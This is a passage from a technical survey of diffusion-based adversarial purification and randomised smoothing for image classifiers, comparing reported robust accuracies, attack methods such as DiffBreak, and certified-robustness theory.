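One proposal is to purify the input several times and return the most common label. If each of ten runs independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, more than half are wrong about 5% of the time. An attacker then has to make most runs fail, so majority voting protects only images that are misclassified occasionally.

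The table gives DiffBreak's results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The first four rows use AutoAttack with the 8/255 budget, and the last row uses smooth perturbations under a different limit.

| Scoring | Classifier | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.46% | 48.05% |
| Worst of 10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 89.06% | 17.19% |
| Majority of 10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.02% | 39.45% |
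| Majority of 128 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 47.72% |
| Majority of 128, smooth perturbations | Both | 92.19% | 2.73% and 3.13% |

When scored on a single run, as before, DiffPure does no worse against the attack with the corrected code than against the earlier attacks, although this attack took only ten steps. The much lower figure in the second row comes mainly from counting an input as a failure if any run on it fails.

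The fall from 48.05% to 17.19% also involves a different classifier and a longer attack. A closer comparison keeps WideResNet-28-10 and purifies each finished adversarial image 20 times. Accuracy is 30.86% if an image counts as a failure when any of its 20 purified versions is misclassified. That attack also differed a little, with twice as many steps but fewer runs per gradient.

The "worst of 10" test is harsher than it sounds, because it purifies the image ten times at every step of the attack and stops at the first wrong label. With up to 100 steps, the attacker has up to 1,000 chances to get a wrong label. Even one run per step gives the attacker up to 100 chances, which is why WideResNet-70-16 scored only 35.16% in that version of the test. An image that failed once during the attack may be labelled correctly when the attacker submits it to the real system, which draws new noise.

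The clean accuracy of 89.06% in the same row is for a single run. Some natural images would also be misclassified at least once in ten runs, and Kassis and colleagues don't report how many. Part of the difference between 89.06% and 17.19% may therefore come from errors that would occur without the attack.

All these scores come from 256 test images, so the sampling error is about five or six percentage points either way. The sample is small because the attack is slow. One gradient averaged over 128 runs takes about 53 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so 100 steps take nearly an hour and a half per image unless the attack succeeds early.

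Gradient errors still inflated DiffPure's measured robustness under worst-of-ten scoring. Kassis and colleagues report that DiffPure's robustness was 22.66% when tested with DiffHammer's own code. That code ran the purifier in small steps but calculated gradients as if the stored images came from larger steps. After they corrected this, the same attack reduced robustness to 10.16%.

Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and eight runs per image. With a WideResNet-50-2 classifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 12.11% in the worst of eight runs and 29.69% by majority vote. With DeiT-S, it was 21.09% and 32.81%. Nie and colleagues had reported 43.18% for DeiT-S, using one run. GDMP with DeiT-S scored almost the same as DiffPure.

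### Smooth perturbations

A typical attack changes each pixel mostly independently of its neighbours, and the noise in DiffPure hides some of this fine pattern. Kassis and colleagues therefore tried smoother changes. Their attack alters the image and then replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using weights chosen separately for each pixel.

The attack limited the change to each image using LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. The limit was 0.05, which earlier work had found to keep changes hard to notice. DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy fell to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it fell to zero for all three classifiers tested.

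These scores aren't directly comparable with those for 8/255, because LPIPS doesn't limit how much a pixel value can change. But this attack is of a kind that nobody had trained against, and resistance to such attacks was DiffPure's main advantage over adversarial training in 2022. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure scored no better, at 0.78%.

### What the theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let Q(x) be the probability that the whole system mislabels the input x, averaged over the purifier's random draws. Call the sequence of images from the noisy input to the final output x̂ a path. Then

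Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂) · p(path | x) d(path)

The input appears only in the second factor. The classifier's response to a given output is fixed, so an attacker can raise Q only by making bad outputs more likely.

The random draws r can also be treated as given, which makes the output an ordinary function x̂ = g(x, r). If everything is smooth enough to exchange the gradient and the average,

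∇Q(x) = the average over r of ∇ₓ P(wrong label | g(x, r))

This is the same rule as in expectation over transformation. A standard attack with exact gradients therefore already optimises through the whole purifier.

An attacker can target the purifier itself, because it is a neural network whose output depends on its input. The theorem's notation describes the attack as changing the network's parameters, but the attacker changes the images the network receives, and the weights stay the same.

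*DiffBreak*, published at NeurIPS in 2025, presents the argument as refuting the claim that diffusion purifiers project inputs onto the natural manifold. The theorem doesn't prove that much, so the case against DiffPure rests on the measured accuracies. The theorem places no lower limit on how far Q can rise within the budget. If a purifier returned the clean image for every input the attacker was allowed to submit, both equations would still hold, but the gradient would be zero and the attack would achieve nothing.

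Kassis and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that attacks designed for diffusion purifiers are unnecessary. Their majority-vote results mostly support this. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% under both the standard attack and DiffAttack, and 38.28% under DiffHammer. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, it was 42.21% under DiffAttack and 32.81% under the standard attack, so the specialised attack was the weaker one.

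Under worst-of-ten scoring on CIFAR-10, however, robust accuracy was 10.16% against the corrected DiffHammer and 17.19% against the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but this one is 18 of the 256 images, more than sampling error would usually produce. DiffHammer concentrates on the purification runs that are easiest to break, so it could well have an advantage when a single failed run counts as a successful attack.

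### The price of voting

Majority voting is the simplest defence against these attacks and needs no new model. For WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, replacing one run per step with a vote over 128 raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 35.16% to 47.72% and its clean accuracy from 89.06% to 92.19%. GDMP's robust accuracy rose more, from 8.59% to 32.81%. Further tests suggested that using more than 128 runs would add little. In 2023, however, Lee and Kim had found that combining several runs raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same.

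A graphics card can process the runs together, so the total time grows more slowly than the number of runs. Purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one run, 6.54 for ten and 26.53 for 128. On ImageNet, one run took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25. Eight was the most that fit in the card's memory.

### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim changed the purifier, splitting purification on CIFAR-10 into eight rounds, with four of 30 noising steps, then two of 50 and two of 125. The first rounds remove some of the attack while there is still little noise to damage the picture. With a vote over ten runs, this method reached 55.82% robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10, nine points more than DiffPure under the same kind of attack. The true figure may be a few points lower, because the attack used surrogate gradients. In DiffBreak's majority-vote test, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 43.75%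 with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact gradients.

The same caution applies to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, whose method adjusts the amount of noise for each input. All its experiments used surrogate gradients.

ADBM, the purifier that Li, Sun and colleagues propose, deals with a weakness in DiffPure's training, which includes no attacked images. ADBM fine-tunes the network on noisy adversarial images. If δ is the attack and a* is the value of a(t) at the starting time t*, the network's target at time t is

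noise + [a* √(1 − a(t)) / ((1 − a*) √a(t))] · δ

At t*, the factor in front of δ is 1/σ, where σ is the relative noise level from the previous section. Subtracting σ times the network's output gives an estimate of the clean image, so a perfect prediction removes the noise and the attack entirely. As t falls to zero, the factor does too, and the network gradually becomes an ordinary denoiser again.

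Li, Sun and colleagues report that ADBM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's on average, with similar clean accuracy. They tested it with full checkpointed gradients, which is a strong test, but before DiffBreak's corrections and smooth perturbations. ADBM also loses some of purification's original appeal, because the defender has to generate attacks for training, but in the paper's tests it resisted unfamiliar attacks much better than adversarial training did.

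*NADD*, from January 2026, uses far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the picture recognisable, it corrects the image during the reverse process so that the result ends up between a minimum and a maximum distance from the original. The minimum matters because an attacked image usually sits near a decision boundary, and an output too close to it may stay on the wrong side. *NADD* also adds extra noise during the reverse process.

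NADD's reported robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.23% at a perturbation size of 4/255, 2.07 percentage points above the previous best. It uses 29 steps on ImageNet and takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-round method on the same hardware.

NADD's headline accuracy was measured under AutoAttack. In Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure's accuracy was about 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. NADD's figure also isn't a worst-of-N score or a result against smooth perturbations. The NADD paper also conjectures that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks" that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, some of the gain may come from misleading the attacker rather than from removing adversarial examples, although the paper claims that NADD doesn't mask gradients. NADD's short chain should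 at least make it easier to check with exact gradients.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeatedly adjust the image instead of running one reverse process. At each step, their method adds a small and a large amount of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The heavily noised version gives a coarse estimate u_c, which has lost most of the attack along with some detail. The lightly noised one gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps more of both. The method then moves the image towards

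u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

where γ controls how much detail to restore. A γ between 0 and 1 gives a blend of the two estimates, while a larger value exaggerates the difference between them. A version with three noise levels works in the same way.

Unlike the other proposals here, TARO was tested against the DiffBreak attack, as well as PGD and AutoAttack with averaged gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas report that it had higher robust accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers under L-infinity attacks, without being trained on any attack. Defending against L2 attacks was harder and required an additional stabilising term or a model of the attack. They also warn that an attacker has to differentiate through every adjustment of the image, including the gradients that the purifier computes. Attacks that skipped this step produced severely inflated scores, and the same flaw had inflated MimicDiffusion's.

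### One attack, many purifiers

Kassis and colleagues suggest that a future purifier might use random dynamics hidden from attackers. MagNet relied on a similar secret, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that such secrecy would work now. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, they ask whether an attack on a public purifier also defeats private ones.

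Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a classifier behind a diffusion purifier that adds random noise and then removes it deterministically. They had full access to this system and used ordinary PGD with averaged gradients. They then gave the resulting images, without adapting them, to eight other purifiers, including DiffPure, MimicDiffusion, the sample-specific method, simple blurring and JPEG compression. With a budget of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. They counted only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the figure.

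The average covers weak filters as well as diffusion models, so it isn't an estimate for diffusion purifiers alone. The public and private systems also shared a classifier, so the attacker had to guess only the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, because attacks made with a weak purifier transferred poorly to the diffusion models. They attribute successful transfer to purifiers trained for the same purpose becoming sensitive to the same changes. If so, choosing a purifier at random for each input would give little protection, just as MagNet's random choice of autoencoder had failed to protect it.

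### Against adversarial training

When attacks use accurate gradients, DiffPure is much less robust than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 66.01% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 55.82% for their own eight-round purifier and 46.84% for DiffPure. The adversarially trained network had 63.38% under AutoAttack. The gap was wider on photographs of house numbers, where DiffPure had 34.30% and the best adversarially trained network had 60.90%.

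The best robust classifiers have improved since then. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's comparison, which covers models up to 2024, has 75.28% robust accuracy, nearly 28 points more than DiffPure with a vote over 128 runs. Its clean accuracy of 93.6% is also slightly higher. An ordinary classifier gives an image the same label every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. It also labels an image in one pass, without the diffusion model's many steps.

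In the 2023 tests, purification and adversarial training scored closest to each other on ImageNet. Under PGD at 4/255, robust accuracy was 39.11% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's multi-round version. The attack on the purifiers used only 20 steps, a tenth of the number used on CIFAR-10, so their scores may be too high.

Diffusion models have also helped adversarial training, the competing method. Li, Sun and colleagues note that researchers use them to generate large numbers of extra training images. Because the images are generated before the classifier is attacked, an attacker has no purification step to exploit.

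## What diffusion purification does to an image

High accuracy under attack doesn't show that DiffPure moves images back to the data manifold, because a purifier could also achieve it by blurring away fine patterns or by adding random noise that makes effective perturbations harder to find. Two research groups tried to separate these effects by examining the purified images and by giving the attacker the random noise in advance.

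### Farther from the clean image

Nie and colleagues described purification as recovering the clean image. If purification does this, its output should be closer to the clean image than the attacked input was. Liu and Wei (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the 8/255 budget and the same noise level as DiffPure. Their purifier used DDPM, a standard diffusion model that works in discrete steps.

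The average L2 distance from the clean images rose from 1.077 for the inputs to 3.641 for the outputs. Spread evenly over the colour values, these distances are about 5 and 17 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look (1 if identical), fell from 0.965 to 0.796. With DDIM, a sampler whose reverse process is deterministic, the distance still rose from 1.080 to 2.810.

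The attack has little to do with this. When Liu and Wei replaced it with random noise of up to 8/255, purification raised the distance from 1.004 to 3.598. With noise four times as strong, purification lowered the distance slightly, from 4.015 to 3.823. Since the final distance barely depends on the perturbation, most of it must come from the purifier. DiffPure first adds noise that moves the image to a distance of about 9, and the reverse process removes only part of that distance.

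Even a perfect diffusion model would change an image, because it draws its output at random from the natural images that fit the noisy one. The output can differ from the clean image in any detail that the noise has hidden, such as the texture of fur or grass, and still be a natural image. So an output far from the clean image isn't necessarily far from the manifold.

The figures rule out an exact projection onto a manifold that contains the clean images. Such a projection would return a point at most twice as far from the clean image as the attacked input was, a limit that averages 2.15 here, but the measured distance is 3.641. Either DiffPure doesn't return the nearest point, or the clean images lie about 1.5 or more from the surface the model has learned.

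### Two kinds of spread

Liu and Wei then separated the effect of the input from the effect of the noise. They purified many slightly perturbed copies of an image, which lay at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre. The outputs spread out to an average distance of 3.282 when each copy received fresh noise, but shrank into a cluster of radius 0.241 when all the copies received the same noise.

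Keeping the noise the same means reusing every random number in the forward and reverse processes. This makes the purifier a deterministic function, which moves neighbouring images closer together. Changing the random numbers moves the whole cluster. The purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the perturbation did.

### When the attacker knows the noise

An exact projection would give the same output whatever random numbers the defence drew, so knowing those numbers would not help an attacker. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much knowing them helps against DiffPure's method. They ran DDPM on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with the 8/255 budget and gave the attacker different parts of the noise.

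| What the attacker knows besides the networks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise in the reverse process | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

Either source of noise gives substantial protection while it stays secret, so we can't use the table to cleanly separate their contributions. With DDIM's deterministic reverse process, the starting noise is the only secret, and an attacker who knew it removed almost all of the robustness.

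Liu and Wei had proposed the same test independently. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% when the attacker averaged gradients over 15 runs, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On 200 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attacks used approximate gradients because Liu and Wei did not have the resources to compute exact ones.

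They write measured robustness as a sum:

measured robust accuracy = accuracy when the attacker knows the noise + remainder due to randomness

The equation is true by definition, since the remainder is whatever is left over. The remainder's size depends on how strong the ordinary attack was. It is 48 points if the comparison starts from plain PGD and 36 if it starts from averaged gradients. When Liu and colleagues attacked their DDPM purifier for 200 steps with 20 runs per gradient, accuracy was 41.02%, about 24 points above their known-noise figure. The known-noise figure came from a shorter attack, so the true gap may be wider.

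 Liu and Wei call the remainder gradient masking, but that explains only part of it. An attacker without the noise has a further handicap, which better gradients can't remove: the attacker must choose the perturbation before the defence draws its random numbers r. If A(δ, r) is 1 when the defence labels the image correctly under perturbation δ, and 0 otherwise, then

average over r of [minimum over δ of A(δ, r)] ≤ minimum over δ of [average over r of A(δ, r)]

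The left side is the accuracy against an ideal attacker who knows the noise, and the right side is the accuracy against one who doesn't. The right side can be much higher because an attacker who doesn't know the noise needs a single perturbation that works for many draws of it.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this handicap when they used a one-step attack to search for a single perturbation that would work against 128 known sets of noise. The loss rose much less than it did when the attack targeted only one set. Randomness therefore gives some protection, as long as the noise stays secret and the attacker can't keep resubmitting the image.

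*PurSAMERE* takes a stricter view, counting a purifier as effective only if it also withstands an attacker who knows the randomness. The paper concedes that this attacker may be less practical, though an attacker could gain this knowledge by learning the seed of the defender's random number generator.

The known-noise test is more informative about projection because it removes protection that a projection could not have supplied. By this test, randomness accounts for more than half of the robustness that Liu and colleagues measured. They write at one point that diffusion purifiers lack the ability to purify perturbations effectively, but in their ICLR 2025 abstract they say only that this ability "can be weak". The softer wording fits the numbers better, since adding a purifier raised the classifier's score from 0% to 16.80%.

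### Why not knowing the noise costs so much

Liu and Wei explain the remainder with a simple geometric model. Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is almost flat and lies at distance γ in the most dangerous direction. A perturbation of length e, at an angle to that direction whose cosine is ρ, changes the label if

e · ρ > γ

The perturbations of length e that satisfy this condition form a cap on a sphere around the image, so Liu and Wei call it the hyperspherical cap model.

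They tested the model on the bare classifier by gradually rotating perturbations from a random direction to an adversarial one, without changing their length. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the path, a sharp transition, as the model predicts. The transition was more gradual for images already close to the boundary.

Once the noise is fixed, the purifier and classifier together have their own adversarial direction, but it changes with the noise. Attacks computed for two different sets of noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. Averaging gradients over 15 runs raised the cosine with the known-noise attack to 0.17. More runs would help only up to a limit, because if any two directions had a cosine of 0.08, the average of infinitely many would have a cosine of √0.08, or about 0.28, with each of them.

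Across the attacks that Liu and Wei tried, the remainder shrank as this cosine grew. But none of those attacks had a cosine between 0.2 and 1, so the curve in that range is a prediction. Real attacks also did more damage than random perturbations with the same length and cosine, which means that the boundary isn't completely flat and that attacks exploit its curvature.

### Compression and robustness

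To explain the accuracy that survives when the attacker knows the noise, Liu and Wei measure how much the purifier f shrinks a small difference η between two inputs:

compression rate = |f(x + η) − f(x)| / |η|

The rate is measured with the noise held fixed and averaged over random perturbations of a clean image x. A rate of 1 means the difference between x and its perturbed version survives in full, and a rate of 0 means it disappears. The table compares this rate with the FID score between purified adversarial images and clean ones, where a lower score means the two sets are more alike. "Reverse only" means the purifier skips the initial noise and only denoises.

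| Purifier | Steps | FID | Compression rate | Accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 20 | 0.198 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.140 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.139 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| Reverse only | 20 | 0.150 | 0.355 | 3.5% |
| Reverse only | 100 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| Reverse only | 150 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| DDIM | 20 | 0.225 | 0.499 | 0.4% |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.145 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
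| DDIM | 150 | 0.148 | 0.241 | 15.6% |

FID is a poor guide to robustness here. In the reverse-only rows, the purified images as a group became less like the clean ones while accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. This is unsurprising because a purifier that turned every cat into a realistic dog, and every dog into a realistic cat, could have an excellent FID score and still cause the classifier to get all those labels wrong.

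The compression rate predicts accuracy much better. Stronger compression goes with higher accuracy in every row, whichever sampler produced it, apart from one reversal of less than half a point. Liu and Wei explain the pattern by the size of the perturbation that reaches the classifier. A compression rate of 0.231 shrinks a perturbation of 8 steps per colour value to about 1.8 steps. The classifier should withstand the attack on every purified image whose nearest misclassified image is farther away than that.

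For 100 steps, this reasoning predicted accuracies of 26.0% for DDPM (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for reverse only (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%). The agreement is good for a method that uses only random perturbations of the purifier's input and the distances to the classifier's own errors, without attacking the purifier.

Besides compression, Liu and Wei require the classifier to label the purified clean images correctly, because a function that returned the same grey square for every input would have a compression rate of 0 but be useless. They suggest designing purifiers for compression and correct labelling instead of relying on randomness.

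### Which differences survive

An exact projection onto a 20-dimensional surface would also compress random perturbations, at a rate of about 0.08. To match DDPM's rate of 0.231, an exact projection would need a surface with about 164 dimensions. The purifier may be keeping far more directions than are needed to represent natural images, or it may be shrinking perturbations along the unwanted directions without removing them.

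Liu and Wei's theory favours gradual shrinking. They start with data that follow a Gaussian distribution and move a point a small step h along the score. A difference between two points, in a direction where the data have variance v, is then multiplied by

1 − h/v

With h = 0.005, for example, a difference in a direction of variance 1 keeps 99.5% of its length at each step, while one in a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 50%. After ten steps, 95% of the first remains and 0.1% of the second. If the data vary widely along the manifold and very little across it, off-manifold differences therefore shrink much faster than on-manifold ones.

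The same analysis applies to each step of a diffusion model. If two inputs receive the same noise, adding it shrinks the difference between them by at most 10%. The reverse process causes the rest of the shrinkage, because the learned scores at neighbouring points converge. When Liu and Wei followed a random perturbation through the reverse process, it shrank quickly at first and then hardly at all, as expected once only the on-manifold part was left.

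This is the best evidence so far that diffusion purification does something like projection. However, the analysis defines on-manifold directions as those in which the learned score changes least, and these are the directions that the purifier compresses least. It therefore can't establish whether natural images really vary in those directions. A blur also removes fine differences and keeps coarse ones. The smooth perturbations that nearly always defeated DiffPure are consistent with either projection or blurring.

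The success of the accuracy predictions is also slightly puzzling, because they use the compression of random perturbations, and an attacker could put the whole budget into directions that survive purification. The measured accuracies were lower than predicted for two of the three samplers, but only by 2 and 6 points. Attacks along the manifold may need larger perturbations than the budget allows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Shamir and colleagues, the average length of these perturbations was 1.87, while the maximum length within the 8/255 budget is 1.74.

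### Training the purifier to remove attacks

Liu and colleagues tried to improve the part of the defence that doesn't depend on randomness. Their method, adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), fine-tunes the diffusion model on perturbations designed to fool a classifier. Since the model expects Gaussian noise, ADDT disguises each perturbation δ:

1. Draw one Gaussian number for each colour value, and arrange the numbers in the same order of size as the values of δ. The largest number goes where δ is largest, and so on.
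2. Mix the result with ordinary noise, add the mixture to a natural image and denoise it in a single step.
3. Adjust δ to raise the classifier's loss on the denoised image. Repeat this five times without changing either network.
4. Train the diffusion model to recover the natural image from the final mixture.

ADBM, described in the previous section, also trains on attacks but does not disguise them as noise. The disguise helps to preserve the model's ability to generate images. Fine-tuning with the disguise worsened the FID score of generated images from 3.2 to 5.2, while fine-tuning without it worsened the score to 13.6.

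The table gives robust accuracy before and after ADDT. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the attacker doesn't know the noise.

| Purifier | 20-step attack | 200-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 47.27% → 51.46% | 41.02% → 46.19% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 55.96% → 62.11% | 48.93% → 55.76% |
| Diffusion model, ImageNet | 46.92% → 48.02% | 35.31% → 35.83% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. Extra training on clean images left DDPM's robust accuracy at 47.27%, so the gain comes from the perturbations, not longer training. The improved purifiers also protected classifiers not used in the fine-tuning. On ImageNet the gain nearly disappeared under the longer attack, and Liu and colleagues suggest a larger model and more data may be necessary.

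Their plots show that ADDT also raised accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, so the diffusion model had become better at removing perturbations. Adding an extra correction at each reverse step works differently, by increasing randomness. It raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

PurSAMERE removes the randomness instead. It scores a candidate image by adding small amounts of noise, denoising the results and measuring their average distance from the candidate. It searches near the input for an image where this distance is low and stays low under small shifts. The method uses the same random numbers every time, and the attacker knows them. The paper reports large gains over earlier purifiers in this setting. However, an attack still has to follow gradients through the search, and a long search made the early attacks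 on Defense-GAN unreliable.

### Telling projection from smoothing

Neither Liu and Wei nor Liu and colleagues measured the distance from a purified image to the manifold. Nobody can measure it for photographs, but it is possible for artificial images such as the letters that Stutz and colleagues drew with a known program. One could train a diffusion model on the letters, purify attacked ones with fixed noise, and search all letters and typefaces for the image the program can draw that is closest to each purified image. If purification is a form of projection, the distance between the two should fall almost to zero, even when the purified image is far from the original letter.

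The program could also be used to measure compression separately along the manifold and across it. A projection should preserve a slight rotation of the letter and remove an equally smooth change that the program can't produce, whereas a smoothing filter would treat both changes similarly.

Random perturbations would not be enough for either measurement because they seldom find the worst errors. The attacker should search within the budget for the input whose purified version lies farthest from any drawable letter. If even that version is close to a drawable letter, the remaining mistakes come from purification producing the wrong letter or from the classifier. If it is far from every drawable letter, the diffusion model has not learned to return inputs reliably to the data manifold.

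## Guarantees from noise and a denoiser

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell as attacks improved, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. A defender can also use Gaussian noise and a denoiser, as DiffPure does, to get a provable guarantee. If the defender denoises and classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, they can prove that no perturbation up to a certain length will change the result.

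### Randomised smoothing

The proof comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in x and returns the label that f is most likely to assign to the noisy input.

Suppose f gives the label c to noisy copies of x with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns c for every input closer to x than the certified radius

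R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where distance is the L2 norm and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but not the L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations up to 1.74 long. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 0.58 is about 2.7 steps per value on the scale from 0 to 255.

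To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that would lose the most votes when an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by |δ|. Among all classifiers that give c a share p of the votes at x, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, c still has a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)

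which is more than half as long as |δ| is less than R. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, but no further.

The same expression appeared earlier as the distance from an image to the nearest error of a linear classifier that is wrong on a fraction 1 − p of noisy copies. There, even a small average error left an error close to the image. With a vote over noisy copies, an isolated error within that distance does little harm, because most of the copies land elsewhere. Training a network to do well on random noise is comparatively easy, and the vote turns this average performance into a worst-case guarantee.

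### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit for p, by a method that errs at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius that the limit gives. Otherwise, abstain.

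The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with the same noise would take about four trillion copies, all classified the same way.

The alternative is to add more noise. At σ = 1, a 96% share is enough for a radius of 1.74, but noise that strong hides most of a small image, so few images reach that share.

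### What the denoiser has to do

A classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead kept an existing classifier and put a denoiser in front of it. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, which may even be random, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as f.

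On CIFAR-10, smoothing an ordinary network without a denoiser gave a certified accuracy of 7% at radius 0.25. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Adding a denoiser raised certified accuracy to 56%, close to the 59% achieved by a network trained on noisy images.

The denoiser here only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution, whereas a purifier has to remove a perturbation chosen by an attacker. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows every weight of the denoiser and optimises through it. A better denoiser raises p and so enlarges the radius, but the certificate is valid however poor the denoiser is.

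A certificate can be valid even when the label is wrong. If a denoiser turned every input into the same grey square, all the noisy copies would get the same label, and with σ = 0.25 the defender could certify a radius of 0.95 around every image. The certificates would be valid because the label would never change, but that label would be correct for only one CIFAR-10 image in ten.

Salman and colleagues also found that the denoiser needn't produce natural-looking images. They trained some denoisers to restore the original pixels and others to preserve the label that the classifier gives the clean image. The label-preserving denoisers left strange artefacts in the images but gave higher certified accuracy.

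They tried the method on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the underlying models. To save money, they used only 100 noisy copies per image. With σ = 0.25 and the usual 0.1% error rate, even a unanimous vote across 100 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.38.

DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise and then applies a random function, so the theorem would cover it if the defender counted enough votes. Its noise on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.17, which would limit the certified radius to about 0.65 with 100,000 noisy copies. The attacks that defeated DiffPure's majority vote could use perturbations up to 1.74 long, well beyond that radius, so they don't contradict the theorem.

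The theorem does not directly cover guided purifiers such as GDMP, which reuse the attacked image at every reverse step instead of using only one noisy copy of it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) allows guidance but limits it with a budget based on differential privacy, which bounds how much a noisy output can reveal about its input.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model and a public classifier without retraining either. They find the diffusion time at which

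σ² = (1 − a) / a

where √a is the factor by which the forward process multiplies the image, as in DiffPure. They multiply the noisy copy by √a, run the network once and classify its estimate of the clean image. With σ = 0.25, the noise is about as strong as DiffPure's on ImageNet.

A single denoising pass worked better than the full reverse process. The full process made sharper images, but at high noise levels they sometimes showed a different object. The single pass gave blurry images of the right object. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the network has all the available information about the image on the first pass, and that the fresh noise added at each later step can only destroy some of it. For a certificate, a blurry image that keeps its label is better than a realistic one from the wrong class, even though the realistic one may be closer to the data manifold.

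The problem seems to be the fresh noise rather than the number of steps. A deterministic sampler that ran the denoiser 35 times per image did better than a single pass. At σ = 1, an ordinary Wide-ResNet correctly classified 53.8% of the sampler's outputs, compared with 35.8% after one pass.

Training on many noise levels also made the denoiser better, even when it was used at only one level. At σ = 0.5, classification accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

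DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, returns to the random reverse process and runs it 40 times on each noisy copy, with ten steps per run. An inner vote picks the most common of the 40 resulting labels as that copy's label. The usual certification procedure then counts these labels over 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image or 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image. The theorem still applies because the inner vote is part of the base classifier. Using more reverse steps raised certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered it without.

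An inner vote improves accuracy on copies that are usually labelled correctly, but makes errors more likely on the rest. If each run has only a 30% chance of giving the right label, a vote of five is right 16% of the time. This may be why *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* found that going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy, for both DensePure and its own method.

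### Certified accuracy by 2025

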